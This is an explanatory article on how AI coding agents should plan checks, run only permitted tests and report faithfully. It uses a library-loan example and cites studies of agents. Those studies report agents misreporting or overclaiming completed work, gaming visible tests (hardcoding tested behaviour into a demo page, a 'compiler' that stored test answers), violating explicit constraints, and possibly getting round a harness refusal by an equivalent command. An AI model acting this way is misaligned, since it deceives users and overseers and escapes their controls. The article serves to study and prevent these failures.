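# Verification discipline for AI coding agents: planning checks, running permitted tests and reporting only what was done

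## What it means for a coding agent to verify its work

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project over many steps, then tells a person or another agent what it did. To verify its work, the agent has to run a check that could show the work to be wrong and report the result accurately. It can do one without the other, for example by accurately reporting a weak check or by overstating what a thorough one showed. The person reading the report often has no other information about what was checked.

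### One session, from request to final report

The model cannot read or change files by itself. A program around it, the harness, supplies the tools, enforces permissions and records what happens. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes gathering context, acting and verifying the results as three phases that blend into each other. All three run on a simple loop. If the model's output requests a tool (read this file, run this command), the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output. The loop ends when the model produces text without requesting a tool, and that text is the final report.

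Anthropic's guide to the loop gives a small example. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for auth.ts. The agent runs the project's tests and gets three failures. It reads the file and the tests, edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then reports in one line, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

How much of this the user sees depends on the setup. Someone at a terminal can follow along and interrupt at any point. A developer who builds the agent into another program can choose to handle only the closing message, which carries the final text, the cost and a field for how the loop ended. A value of "success" in that field means only that the loop ended normally, rather than with an error or at a limit on turns or spending. It doesn't show that the code works. Claude Code also saves a full transcript, with each message, tool call and result,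 to a file on the user's machine, but a complex task can chain dozens of tool calls, so the transcript takes time to read.

Agents also read reports. When a main agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, it receives only the subagent's final response and bases its own report partly on that response.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes much the same design at OpenAI. He points out that the main output is often the edited code, but every turn still ends with a message that signals the work is over. Neither company's description of the basic loop includes a step that compares this closing message with the earlier tool results. Unless a team adds one, the user receives the model's final text unchanged.

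### Tests and exit codes

A check is any action that can show that a change is wrong, such as a test, a build, a type check (an automatic search for values of the wrong kind), or a person trying the feature. A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the result with the expected one.

Suppose a public library asks a coding agent to let members renew a loan online for 21 more days, unless another member has reserved the book. A unit test checks one piece of code alone, such as whether the date function returns 22 March when given a due date of 1 March. An integration test checks several pieces together, such as whether the renewal code finds a reservation in a test database and refuses the renewal. An end-to-end test uses the whole system as a member would, by logging in, pressing "Renew" and looking for the new date on the page. Unit tests are fast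 and show which piece is faulty. End-to-end tests are slower and need more of the system running, but they can catch faults in how the pieces work together.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault of that kind from a recorded session. An agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and search again to see every serious finding. The page's search code still requested 100 results each time, so the new default was never used, though a unit test of it would have passed.

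When a command ends, it returns a number called the exit code. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure. Test programs usually return zero if every test that ran passed, but a zero doesn't show how many tests ran or whether any of them touched the changed code. If the agent runs only the date tests in the library project, it will get a zero even if the reservation rule is broken.

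### Verification and validation

Software engineering distinguishes verification from validation. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017), a joint vocabulary of three standards bodies, defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Validation concerns whether people can use the system for its intended purpose. The vocabulary's notes summarize verification as "The system has been built right" and validation as "The right system has been built", and add that a system can meet its stated requirements and still be unsuitable for its actual users.

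Suppose the library's new button adds 21 days and refuses reserved books, as requested, so the change passes verification. But if the library wanted the feature because members forget due dates and run up fines, a button they must remember to press may not help much, and automatic renewal would have served them better. None of the tests above could reveal that. A coding agent can do a lot of verification alone, but for validation it mostly depends on someone who knows what the change is for.

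Everyday usage mixes "verify" and "validate". OpenAI's *Prompting* advises users to let Codex "verify its work" and, in the next sentence, to include steps to "validate a feature". The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) that the regulatory definitions of both terms can confuse readers who know the software industry's usage. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA also observed that many software textbooks and articles use the terms interchangeably. Even the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary defines both "verification test" and "validation test" as a test of whether a system meets its specified requirements. An agent's report is therefore clearer if it names the command and its result instead of just saying "validated".

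### Three duties

To verify its work honestly, an agent must state its checks before it changes the code, run only the checks it is permitted to run, and report only what it did.

Stating the checks first sets the standard before the agent has results that could influence it. OpenAI's *Best practices* advises users to include a "Done when" condition in the request, such as passing tests or a bug that no longer reproduces. The agent can turn that condition into a check plan, which lists the checks it will run and the result each should give. For the library, the plan would name the date test, the reservation test and the browser test. If the agent later reports only on the date and reservation tests, a reader with the plan can see that the browser test is missing from the report.

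Permission matters because running a check can itself have side effects. The library's browser test might send real emails to members, or write to the live loan records. Harnesses let users approve or block commands for this reason. Anthropic notes that when the harness denies a tool, the agent typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Reporting the block is safe, but a different approach may be another way of doing what the user has just forbidden. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 episodes from real sessions in which a developer corrected or pushed back against an agent. They sorted the episodes into seven kinds, and the most common was the violation of an explicit constraint.

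An agent can run its tests and still overclaim, making its work look more complete or better checked than it is. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares four coding agents. Claude Code and Codex CLI, the two whose tool calls could be read automatically, ran the test suite before the final message in all 288 steps. Across all four agents, the study still confirmed 13 overclaims. It judged them using tests hidden from the agents, so it compares claims with outcomes and not with the agents' own records. In one case, Codex CLI claimed completion although no hidden test passed, but in the same message it honestly disclosed that its own tests had failed because a package was missing.

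### Good work and truthful reports

Yang and colleagues treat task success and faithful reporting as distinct properties, and argue that evidence of success does not show that the report is faithful. They consider a report faithful if the agent's records support its claims about the work. All four combinations of success and faithfulness are possible. In the table below, the case of good work with a faithful report is Anthropic's documentation example. The other cases come from Yang and colleagues, who wrote the faithful version of the plugin report to show what the agent could have told the user.

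| | Faithful report | Unfaithful report |
|---|---|---|
| **Work succeeded** | The agent fixes the code, reruns three failing tests, gets three passes and reports three passes. | The agent creates and commits four to-do files, then reports that pending to-dos rose from 6 to 14. The real total is 10. |
| **Work failed** | A rebuilt plugin hangs at startup. The agent reports a 19-millisecond test against a stand-in client and lists real startup as unchecked. | The same plugin hangs. The agent cites the same test and assures the user that startup should be normal. |

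The two plugin reports describe the same work. A user who reads the faithful one knows that real startup is still an open question. The user who received the original tried again straight away, expecting the plugin to work, and it hung. The original was hedged with a "should" and asked the user to retry, but Yang and colleagues still judged that its closing assurance went beyond the evidence, because the test had never touched the services the plugin depends on in real use.

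The wrong to-do total still caused extra work, though it looks harmless by comparison because the files did exist. The project's status file also held the wrong number, and correcting it required a pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code).

Strong test results can make an unfaithful report more persuasive. In another of their cases, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done." It had pushed them to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed.

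### When the report is all anyone reads

A developer who follows every command can catch an exaggerated claim immediately. Developers lose that safeguard when they hand over a whole task and come back later, as vendors encourage them to do. OpenAI lists watching Codex step by step among new users' common mistakes, and Anthropic tells its users to "Delegate, don't dictate". In the ordinary prompt-and-reply loop, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent itself judges when it has completed the task.

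Yang and colleagues observe that when work is delegated, the report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the result, and the only one a later agent has when it picks up the job. A false claim that gets through review may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work will read the report and not retrace the actions behind it. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.

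Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of breakdowns between developers and agents fell over the period they studied, but inaccurate self-reporting and constraint violations made up a growing share of the breakdowns that remained. They counted a breakdown only if the developer noticed it and objected in the conversation. Developers who read only the final report will notice fewer breakdowns, so such counts probably miss more as delegation becomes more common.

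One partial remedy is to ask the agent for evidence. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a short practical guide, recommends that the agent supply the test output or a screenshot instead of just claiming success. Reading the evidence takes less time than repeating the check, and a reviewer can do it even if nobody watched the session.

### False, unsupported and omitted

A report can mislead in different ways, and each calls for a different comparison with the records.

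A statement is false if the records contradict it. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, including a button on a chart. It had imported the tooltip component into the chart's code but never added it to the button.

A statement is unsupported if it goes beyond what the records show, even if it turns out to be true. An agent investigating silent audio in an application stated as fact that one browser function produces a stream without any sound data. An earlier delegated assessment had only raised this as a possibility. The agent's replacement code built successfully, but that did not show why the audio was silent, and no other observation had isolated the cause.

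Deciding what counts as support for a claim takes some judgement. Yang and colleagues did not mark a claim unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't tested it. In one borderline report, the agent claimed that installing some packages had generated a file. The file had been absent beforehand and the installation had succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. The researchers' automatic detector flagged the claim, but the human annotators accepted it because the command normally creates that file.

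An omission occurs when a report leaves out information the recipient needed. In the library project, "The date and reservation tests pass" could be true and supported by the transcript, but it would still mislead if the browser test had failed and the agent left that out. Checking each sentence of the report against the transcript won't expose the omission, so the reader has to start from the check plan or the transcript and look for what the report is missing. Yang and colleagues warn that a scoring system that rewards only the absence of false claims will favour omission. In the tooltip case, the agent could have scored well by dropping the whole claim, including the locations it really had updated.

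A reader can apply these labels by comparing the report with the records, without establishing intent. The same label applies whether the model lost an early result when the harness condensed a long conversation, drew a careless inference, or learned in training that confident endings earn reward. Calling a report a lie would require further evidence about what the model represented as true when it wrote the report, which a mismatch between report and transcript does not provide.

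## Stating the expected checks before changing the code

The agent writes a check plan before it edits any code. The plan can be a few lines in the conversation or a file in the project. For each behaviour the user asked for, it gives a check, the command that runs it, and the result the agent expects before and after the change. It also lists what the agent will not check.

From here on, the example is a slightly different version of the public library's loan system. Its renewal function works, but it adds 21 days every time a member uses it, without limiting renewals or checking for reservations. The library asks a coding agent to allow at most two renewals of a loan, and none when another reader has reserved the book. The project has 240 tests.

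### From the request to the plan

The agent first turns the request into behaviours that someone could observe from outside the code, such as "The system refuses a third renewal and leaves the due date unchanged". "The loan record has a renewal counter" doesn't qualify, because the counter could exist without any code using it. Daniel Vaughan's *The ExecPlan Pattern* (2026), a guide to the plan format that OpenAI recommends for Codex, makes the same distinction. Its example of a good criterion is that a service's health page returns "OK", and its example of a poor one is that the agent added a data structure named HealthCheck.

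The agent needs four new tests. Two check the refusals that the library's request calls for. The other two check that the first and second renewals still go through, since code that refused every renewal would pass the refusal tests.

Next comes the exact command for each check. "Run the tests" could mean the four new tests or all 244, and someone reading the final report couldn't tell which. A plan template that a user reconstructed on OpenAI's forum, in *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, has a section for literal commands that a novice could copy and paste. The library project uses pytest, a common program for running Python tests, so its plan might look like this:

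| Behaviour | Command | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first renewal adds 21 days | `pytest tests/test_renewals.py` | Pass | Pass |
| A second renewal adds 21 days | same | Pass | Pass |
| The system refuses a third renewal | same | **Fail** | Pass |
| The system refuses to renew a book that another reader has reserved | same | **Fail** | Pass |
| Everything the 240 existing tests cover | `pytest` | Note any failures | No new failures |

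Below the table, the agent notes that these checks don't cover the message a member sees on the web page after a refusal, or two renewal requests for the same loan arriving at the same time.

Requests also leave gaps that the agent has to fill. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from incomplete client requirements, tells its coding agent to make a reasonable choice in such cases but not to invent extra mandatory rules. If the library's agent decided that members with unpaid fines can't renew and wrote a test for it, the passing test would make the agent's invention look like a requirement.

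### Why the plan comes first

Suppose the agent writes the code first and makes a small mistake. The code refuses a renewal only if the loan has already been renewed more than twice, when it should refuse after two renewals, so a member can renew three times. If the agent then writes its tests by running the code and noting what happens, it will find that the fourth renewal fails, and it may well write a test called "renewals stop at the limit" that confirms this. That test passes even though the code doesn't do what was requested. If the agent had planned the check "refuses a third renewal" before writing the code, the resulting test would fail and reveal the mistake.

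An agent that writes its tests late could avoid this trap by rereading the request first. But writing them early also lets the user object to a wrong expectation before the agent builds on it. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* recommends plans partly so that the user can check the approach before a long implementation begins.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests in real open-source projects, where each request built on the last. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chained ones. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the drop to mistakes the agents missed because they declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests couldn't catch the mistake. The study shows that relying on self-chosen tests can harm later work, but it doesn't show whether writing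 tests before the code helps, because it didn't compare them with tests written afterward.

Programmers who do this routinely call it test-first or test-driven development. They write a small test, watch it fail, write enough code to make it pass, tidy the code and repeat. *TDD-Agent* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The model writes executable tests before the implementation, then refines tests and code together as it runs them. Letting the tests change is useful because the first version of a test may be wrong. It also brings back some of the danger, because the model can make a failing test pass by changing the test to fit the code.

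The evidence that test-first work helps agents is encouraging but limited. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) had two agents, running on the same model, build 20 web applications with and without test-driven strategies. Each test-driven strategy scored higher on average than the plain version of the same agent. With other models, however, the study also found that some test verdicts were wrong. These verdicts led the agent to repair things that worked, made sound tests flip between pass and fail, and used up the allowed feedback before the agent reached the real defects.

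### Knowing the right answer

A test needs a source for its expected result, which software engineers call a test oracle. For the third renewal, the oracle is the library's own statement that an item can be renewed at most twice. Often no complete and reliable oracle exists, which is known as the oracle problem. A 2015 survey by Earl Barr and colleagues treats this as one of the basic open problems of software testing, and *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) draws on that survey. Most oracles in practice are partial, so a program can satisfy one without doing everything it should.

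The library's sentence is also incomplete. Some loans will already have five renewals when the change goes live, and it is unclear from the request whether those members can keep the book until the current due date or have to return it immediately. The agent can't find this out by running the code, but it can ask, or choose an interpretation and record it in the plan. *TDD-Agent* describes an earlier system, TiCoder, that shows users candidate tests to find out what they meant. A librarian can probably answer "This loan has five renewals. Should the system refuse a sixth?" more easily than a general question about requirements.

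Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, show how much depends on which oracle a tester picks. The three researchers, at Northwestern University, collected 112 historical security bugs from 84 open-source projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. They put each agent-written patch through four checks, and each check answers a different question:

| Check | Question it answers |
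|---|---|
| Build | Does the project still compile? |
| Crash input | Does the input that triggered the bug still crash the program? |
| Existing tests | Does everything that earlier tests cover still work? |
| Maintainers' new tests | Does the patch behave as the developers intended on inputs close to the bug? |

One of their examples is a crash in `range()`, a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed when one endpoint was the number 9.9 and the other was an empty array. One possible patch adds a check, at the point of the crash, that rejects any endpoint that isn't text. This stops the crash and passes all the existing tests, but it also raises an error when a number is paired with a numeral in text form, such as 9.9 and '0', which PHP is supposed to accept. The maintainers' fix still accepts that pair, and they added a test for it.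 Without that test, the two patches look equally good. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, had already pointed out that the tests developers add alongside a fix often record information such as where the root cause is and which kind of fix is best.

Overall, with Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of three models that Le and colleagues compared, 90.2% of patches stopped the crash and 60.7% passed the maintainers' tests. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. Some of these may be acceptable patches, because a maintainers' test can be too narrow, but the PHP case shows that others aren't.

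### What the agent gains from the exact commands

Le and colleagues also measured what an agent gains from knowing how to build and test the project. They ran an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.0 on all 112 bugs twice. In one run, the prompt included the evaluators' build and test scripts. In the other, the agent had to work out how to build and test the project from the project's files.

On the 25 C/C++ bugs, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 72% to 92%, or from 18 bugs to 23. The share rose much less for Rust and fell slightly for Go. Le and colleagues say this is because Go and Rust projects mostly build and test with the same standard commands, while C/C++ projects each have their own. The 20-point gain applies only to stopping the crash, though Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* presents it as a rise in the agent's "success rate". Across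 all 112 bugs, the share that passed the maintainers' tests rose from 41.1% to 43.8%, or three more bugs. Each condition had a single run, so a difference that small could be chance.

So the commands helped the agent test its patches, at least where the commands were hard to find, but gave it little information about what a correct patch would do. Supplying them still takes little effort, because a team can write them once in the project's rules file and they can be copied into every check plan.

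*Take It From Here* (2026) tests agents that take over an existing project. In one experiment, it gave agents a better description of the goal by supplying the correct requirements as they should stand after the change. Agents in the main experiment had to work from the project's full history. With the correct requirements, the share of projects that built rose from 58.56% to 96.40%, and the share that passed the tests of existing behaviour rose from 51.35% to 90.99%. Success on the tests for the new behaviour rose only from 6.31% to 9.01%. The clearer target apparently helped the agents see what to leave alone, but they still struggled to write the change. Similarly, a check plan can show the library that the agent's code is wrong, but it doesn't make the agent better at writing it.

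### Proving that a test can fail

A test that passes whatever the code does is worthless, but it looks the same as a good one in a list of passes. The easiest way to catch such tests is to run the new tests on the old code. The library's old code accepts any number of renewals and ignores reservations, so the third-renewal test and the reservation test must both fail. If either passes, the system already enforces that rule or the test doesn't exercise it, and the agent should find out which before editing anything.

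The test also has to fail for the right reason. A test with a misspelled function name fails before the change too, but that failure has nothing to do with renewals. The plan can guard against this by stating why the test should fail, in this case because the system accepted the third renewal and moved the due date.

The other two tests pass both before and after the change, so those results don't show whether they can fail. To find out, the agent could deliberately break a temporary copy of the code, for example by making a renewal add no days, and run the tests again. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, uses this technique, called mutation testing, to score agents' tests. The better models on that benchmark wrote fewer tests, aimed them at specific gaps and caught more of the faults, so a high number of new tests in a final report is weak evidence of good testing.

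Even a test that failed at first can later pass for the wrong reason. *SecProbe* (2026), which examines how agents repair security flaws, found incomplete repairs that had passed the agent's own tests because some other check in the program produced the expected rejection. The library's tests could easily have this fault. Suppose the reservation test uses a loan that has already been renewed twice. It fails on the old code, as it should. After the change, the two-renewal limit refuses the request, so the test passes even if the agent forgot the reservation rule. The reservation test therefore needs a loan that has not been renewed, and the third-renewal test needs a book that nobody has reserved.

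Agents' use of mocks in tests adds another risk. A mock is a stand-in that returns a fixed answer in place of a real component. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to add mocks, and warns that tests with mocks may be easier to generate but worse at checking real interactions. If the library's agent replaced the reservation lookup with a mock that always returns "reserved", the test would pass even if the real lookup searched the wrong table. The paper recommends that teams put guidance on mocks in rules files such as CLAUDE.md.

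The other risk is a test file that doesn't compare anything. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that thousands of agent-written test files contained more lines that print a value than assertions, which compare a value with a required one and fail if they differ. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 prints and 5 assertions per issue. Printing is a reasonable way to explore unfamiliar code, but a script that only prints the new due date will usually end with exit code zero even if the date is wrong, so the agent has to notice the error by reading the output.

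### When the agent works towards the tests

All this assumes that the agent treats its checks as evidence about the work, but it may instead treat passing them as the goal. Ma and colleagues at Microsoft studied this by giving agents a working data table built in React, a web framework, and asking them to rebuild it in Angular, another web framework, as a package of components that other programmers could use in their own applications. The original table served as the specification, so the agents could run it to see how any feature should behave.

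The researchers had 222 browser tests of the table's behaviour, all of which the original table passed. The tests ran against a small demonstration page that used the package, because a browser can only test components that are on a page. The two agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI running Claude Opus 4.7 and the same tool running GPT-5.5. Each agent worked three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total, and could never read the tests' code. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests as they worked and see the name of each one that passed or failed. The prompt for one of these two conditions described the tests as an aid to development and told the agent not to treat them as the goal. The prompt for the other left out this warning.

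Without the tests, both agents delivered real but unfinished packages, which scored from 148 to 189 out of 222. The agents had checked their work with their own unit tests, which didn't cover the behaviours that depend on someone clicking and dragging in a browser. One agent, whose package was missing 33 behaviours, had considered a browser test but decided that its unit tests covered the logic.

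When the tests were available, agents used them in 11 of 12 runs, and all 11 scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, the agent had written at least some of the tested behaviour, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration page. The package either lacked that behaviour or contained a version that nothing used. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no package that a programmer could install to reuse the table, yet the agent reported a finished table with "222 passed".

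Ma and colleagues confirmed this by deliberately breaking code. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the package's column-resizing code with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they made the same change to a package from a Claude run that the demonstration page did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed. They repeated the experiment on every unused component they had found, and the scores never depended on the package.

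Claude kept to the package in all three runs with the warning, but in only one of the three without it. GPT-5.5 didn't keep to the package in either of the two runs in which it used the tests despite the warning. We can't tell from so few runs of a single task how common the behaviour is, and Ma and colleagues leave that question open. The 222 tests covered what the table does but not whether it was reusable, which was half of the request. A check plan that also required a new, empty application to import the package and sort a table with it would have exposed the missing or unused sorting code.

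Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured a similar gap on 30 larger tasks, from a small parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of each feature on its own. A second, held-out set combined the same features, and the written specification already required every combination. For a database, for instance, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test did both at once. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one:

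gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the held-out ones has a gap of 43 points. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its average gap was between 43 and 48 points, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. The worst gaps grew with program size. None exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but some reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines. Program size predicted the gap only roughly, and stronger models tended to have smaller gaps.

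Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursues the score at the expense of the user's goal. The term fits their most striking case, a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs and looked up the answers. It fits less well when an agent builds two features that work separately but fail together, because an honest programmer can make that mistake too. In both cases, the visible tests made the program look better than it was.

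The library's four tests have a gap of this kind because none of them places a reservation between the first renewal and the second. Code that looks for reservations only on the first renewal would pass all four tests and still let a member renew a book a second time while someone else was waiting for it. A fifth test would cover this case. If the agent keeps to four, it should list the case in the plan as unchecked.

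### Whether agents' own tests raise success rates

Agents write tests about as often as people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found tests in 42.9% of pull requests made with agents and 40.0% of those written by humans. It is less clear whether the tests improve the agents' code.

Chen and colleagues studied this using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, where a fix succeeds if it passes the benchmark's own tests. Models that wrote tests more often did not tend to solve more issues. GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

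They then changed the instructions. When asked to write at least one new test file per issue, GPT-5.2 mostly complied and solved 359 issues, as many as before, although 27 of these were newly solved and replaced 27 it no longer solved. Gemini 3 Pro, given the same request, solved five fewer issues than before. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner were instead told not to write new test files, and they solved 13 and 9 fewer, respectively. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but the results for the last two models are also compatible with a real loss of several percentage points, so they don't show that the tests are useless. Agents without new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try things out on the command line.

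*ExecCritic* (2026) suggests that the quality of tests matters more than their presence. One agent wrote tests for an issue, and another used them as feedback while repairing the code. The best case for comparison used feedback from the benchmark's own tests, the closest thing these issues have to a correct oracle.

| Repairing model and benchmark | No added tests | Its own model's tests | GPT-5.6's tests | Benchmark's tests |
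|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | (same) | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | (same) | 73.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 65.3% | 69.4% |

The weaker model, Qwen, did worse with its own tests than with none, presumably because wrong tests led it to break correct code. Qwen improved when GPT-5.6 wrote the tests. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's tests added less than a point, while correct tests would have added nearly 12. The agents could make good use of correct tests but had trouble writing them, as one would expect from the oracle problem.

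This is a reason for the library to have a person look over the four expected results, which takes a minute, and not to count on the tests to improve the code. The tests also have a use that success rates don't measure. If the third-renewal test failed before the change and passed after it, the librarian has a specific reason to believe the final report's line about third renewals.

### Short plans and changed plans

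Planning takes time and costs money. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write new test files, it produced about 20% more output but did not solve more issues. If an agent wrote a plan for every typo fix, users would learn to skip reading the plans.

An instruction file from OpenAI's code, *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)*, requires a full plan for new features, for work in several steps or files, and for anything likely to take more than about an hour. The plan is optional for trivial fixes, but an agent that skips it on a substantial task must give a reason. For the longest jobs, OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* divides the work into milestones, each with its own acceptance criteria and commands, so that the agent can finish and check one before starting the next.

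A one-line check plan is enough if the change has a single visible effect and an existing check covers it. For example, "Correct the spelling of 'reservation' on the loans page; a search for the old spelling should find one match now and none afterwards" is a complete plan. The length of the edit is a poor guide to how long the plan should be. Changing 21 to 14 in the renewal function alters only one number, but it needs a longer plan because it affects every member's due date and perhaps the fines and reminder emails as well.

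Plans also turn out to be wrong, since the agent writes them before it knows the code well. OpenAI calls its plans "living documents", and the template on its forum includes a decision log and a record of surprises that the agent must keep up to date. According to Vaughan, each change of course goes into the log with its reason, date and author. If the library's agent notices halfway through the work that there is a problem with reservations between renewals, it can add the case to the plan and note when and why it did so.

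Revisions that make a check easier to pass need the most care. Suppose the third-renewal test still fails after the change, and the agent edits the plan to require the system to accept a third renewal. The edit is legitimate if the librarian has just explained that "at most twice" didn't include the renewal at the front desk. But if the agent's only reason is that the code accepts three renewals, it has fitted the check to the code. The log should keep the old expectation next to the new one, with the reason for the change and the name of whoever decided on it, so that a reader can tell which happened.

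## Deciding which checks the agent may run

The library's check plan ends with the command `pytest`, which runs every test in the project. Twelve of the 240 existing tests send real email to readers. The plan calls for running `pytest` once before the change and once after it, so those readers would get two rounds of notices about loans that exist only in the tests. The agent therefore has to decide which checks it may run before it runs any of them, including the baseline run before the change, which shows what already fails.

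A check is permitted if the user, the project's rules and the harness all allow it. For the library, that leaves 228 of the existing tests plus the four new ones.

### Side effects of tests

Besides returning a pass or a failure, a test can change something or use something up. Here are some common side effects, with an example of each from a library:

| What the test does | What could go wrong |
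|---|---|
| Sends mail | Readers get overdue notices for books they never borrowed |
| Spends money | A text-message service charges for every reminder |
| Alters a shared database | Staff at the desk see test loans among the real ones |
| Uses a credential | With an administrator's password, a faulty test can delete any record |
| Reaches the network | The test sends readers' names to an outside service |
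| Occupies scarce machines | A load test slows the catalogue during opening hours |

Many tests, such as a unit test that calculates a due date, touch nothing outside the program's own memory. Integration and end-to-end tests are riskier because they use more of the real system, but an agent that avoided them all would give up some of its most useful checks.

The risk also depends on where the test runs. A test that sends reminders may be harmless on a developer's laptop, where the settings point to a dummy mail server, but the same test may send real mail from the library's machine.

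### From reading the test to asking the user

The agent reads the test before running it, because a trial run might have side effects. It also reads the code the test calls, any shared setup that runs automatically (in pytest, often `conftest.py`), and the settings that determine which database or mail server the test uses. In the library project, the twelve tests are all in `tests/test_notices.py`. They call the function that sends overdue notices, and the settings contain the address of the library's live mail server and a list of real readers.

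The agent then looks for an explicit permission or ban in the user's messages, the rules file and the harness's settings. These can conflict. Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_1_prompt.md* reproduces OpenAI's instructions to its GPT-5.1 model in Codex, which rank the user's direct instructions above the rules file, AGENTS.md, and a rules file deeper in the project above one nearer the top. A user can therefore lift a ban in the rules file, but only if they know what it covers. For example, a librarian who writes "run all the tests" without knowing about the twelve that email her readers hasn't decided to send those emails.

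Likewise, the agent should take a general request such as "Test this thoroughly" as permission only for checks without side effects. The user wants care, but may not accept the emails, charges or altered records that a thorough test might cause. Specific permission has limits too. If the librarian agrees to one run of the notice tests, the agent should save it for the end rather than run them after every edit, because each run sends twelve more emails.

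Among the checks it may run, the agent should prefer the narrowest one that answers its question. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 prompt recommends starting with tests as specific as possible to the changed code and then moving to broader ones, in order to catch problems efficiently. Starting narrow also limits side effects. To find out whether the system refuses a third renewal, the agent needs only `tests/test_renewals.py`. To find out whether the change broke something elsewhere, it can replace the plan's last command with this one:

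`pytest --ignore=tests/test_notices.py`

This skips the notice tests and runs everything else. If the agent also needs to check whether the notices show the right due date, it may be able to call the function that writes the text without calling the one that sends it. That would test the wording but not delivery.

If permission is still unclear, the agent asks, stating the side effect and what the user would lose by refusing. For example, it might write, "Twelve tests send real overdue notices to readers. May I run them? The other 228 send no mail, but they don't check the notices." If nobody answers, the agent runs the 228 and lists the twelve as not run.

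When the harness refuses a command, the refusal also covers any other command that would have the same effect. If it blocks `pytest tests/test_notices.py`, the agent could still run the same tests from a short Python script, but that would send readers the same mail. The GPT-5.1 prompt instructs the model to "persevere even when function calls fail" and to resolve blockers itself, which is sensible advice when a file is missing but not when a command has been refused.

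### How Claude Code and Codex express permission

Users of both tools can attach one of three decisions to a command:

| Decision | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Run it without asking | `allow` | `allow`, which also runs it outside the sandbox |
| Ask the user first | `ask` | `prompt` |
| Refuse | `deny` | `forbidden` |

A sample configuration in travis.media's *Claude Code Permission Modes* allows the project's build command, asks before `git push` (which sends commits to a shared server) and denies `rm`, which deletes files. If several rules match a command in Codex, the strictest applies. A Codex rule can also include a written reason, and OpenAI suggests that a `forbidden` rule should name an alternative if there is one. The library's `forbidden` rule could name the `--ignore` command as the alternative.

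In Claude Code, the permission mode sets the baseline for what the agent may run. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Manual mode requires review of every action. At the other extreme, `bypassPermissions` skips the ordinary prompts, but deny rules still block calls. Teams can also add hooks, small programs that run before a tool call and can deny it. If a hook allows the call, Claude Code still applies the deny and ask rules, so a careless hook can't override a deny rule.

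Codex combines two layers. OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox mode, which limits what a command can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. On a user's own machine, the operating system enforces the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that it typically confines the agent to the current project folder, with network access off by default. There are three common approval policies:

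- `untrusted`: Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set.
- `on-request`: Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it.
- `never`: Codex doesn't ask.

Command rules don't control tests well, because they match the text of a command, which doesn't show a test's side effects. A ban on `pytest tests/test_notices.py` wouldn't catch plain `pytest`, which runs the same twelve tests. With Codex's default settings, the sandbox would still stop the mail, since the tests couldn't reach the mail server. But if the library's developer tires of prompts and adds an `allow` rule for `pytest`, Codex will run the tests outside the sandbox and the mail will go out.

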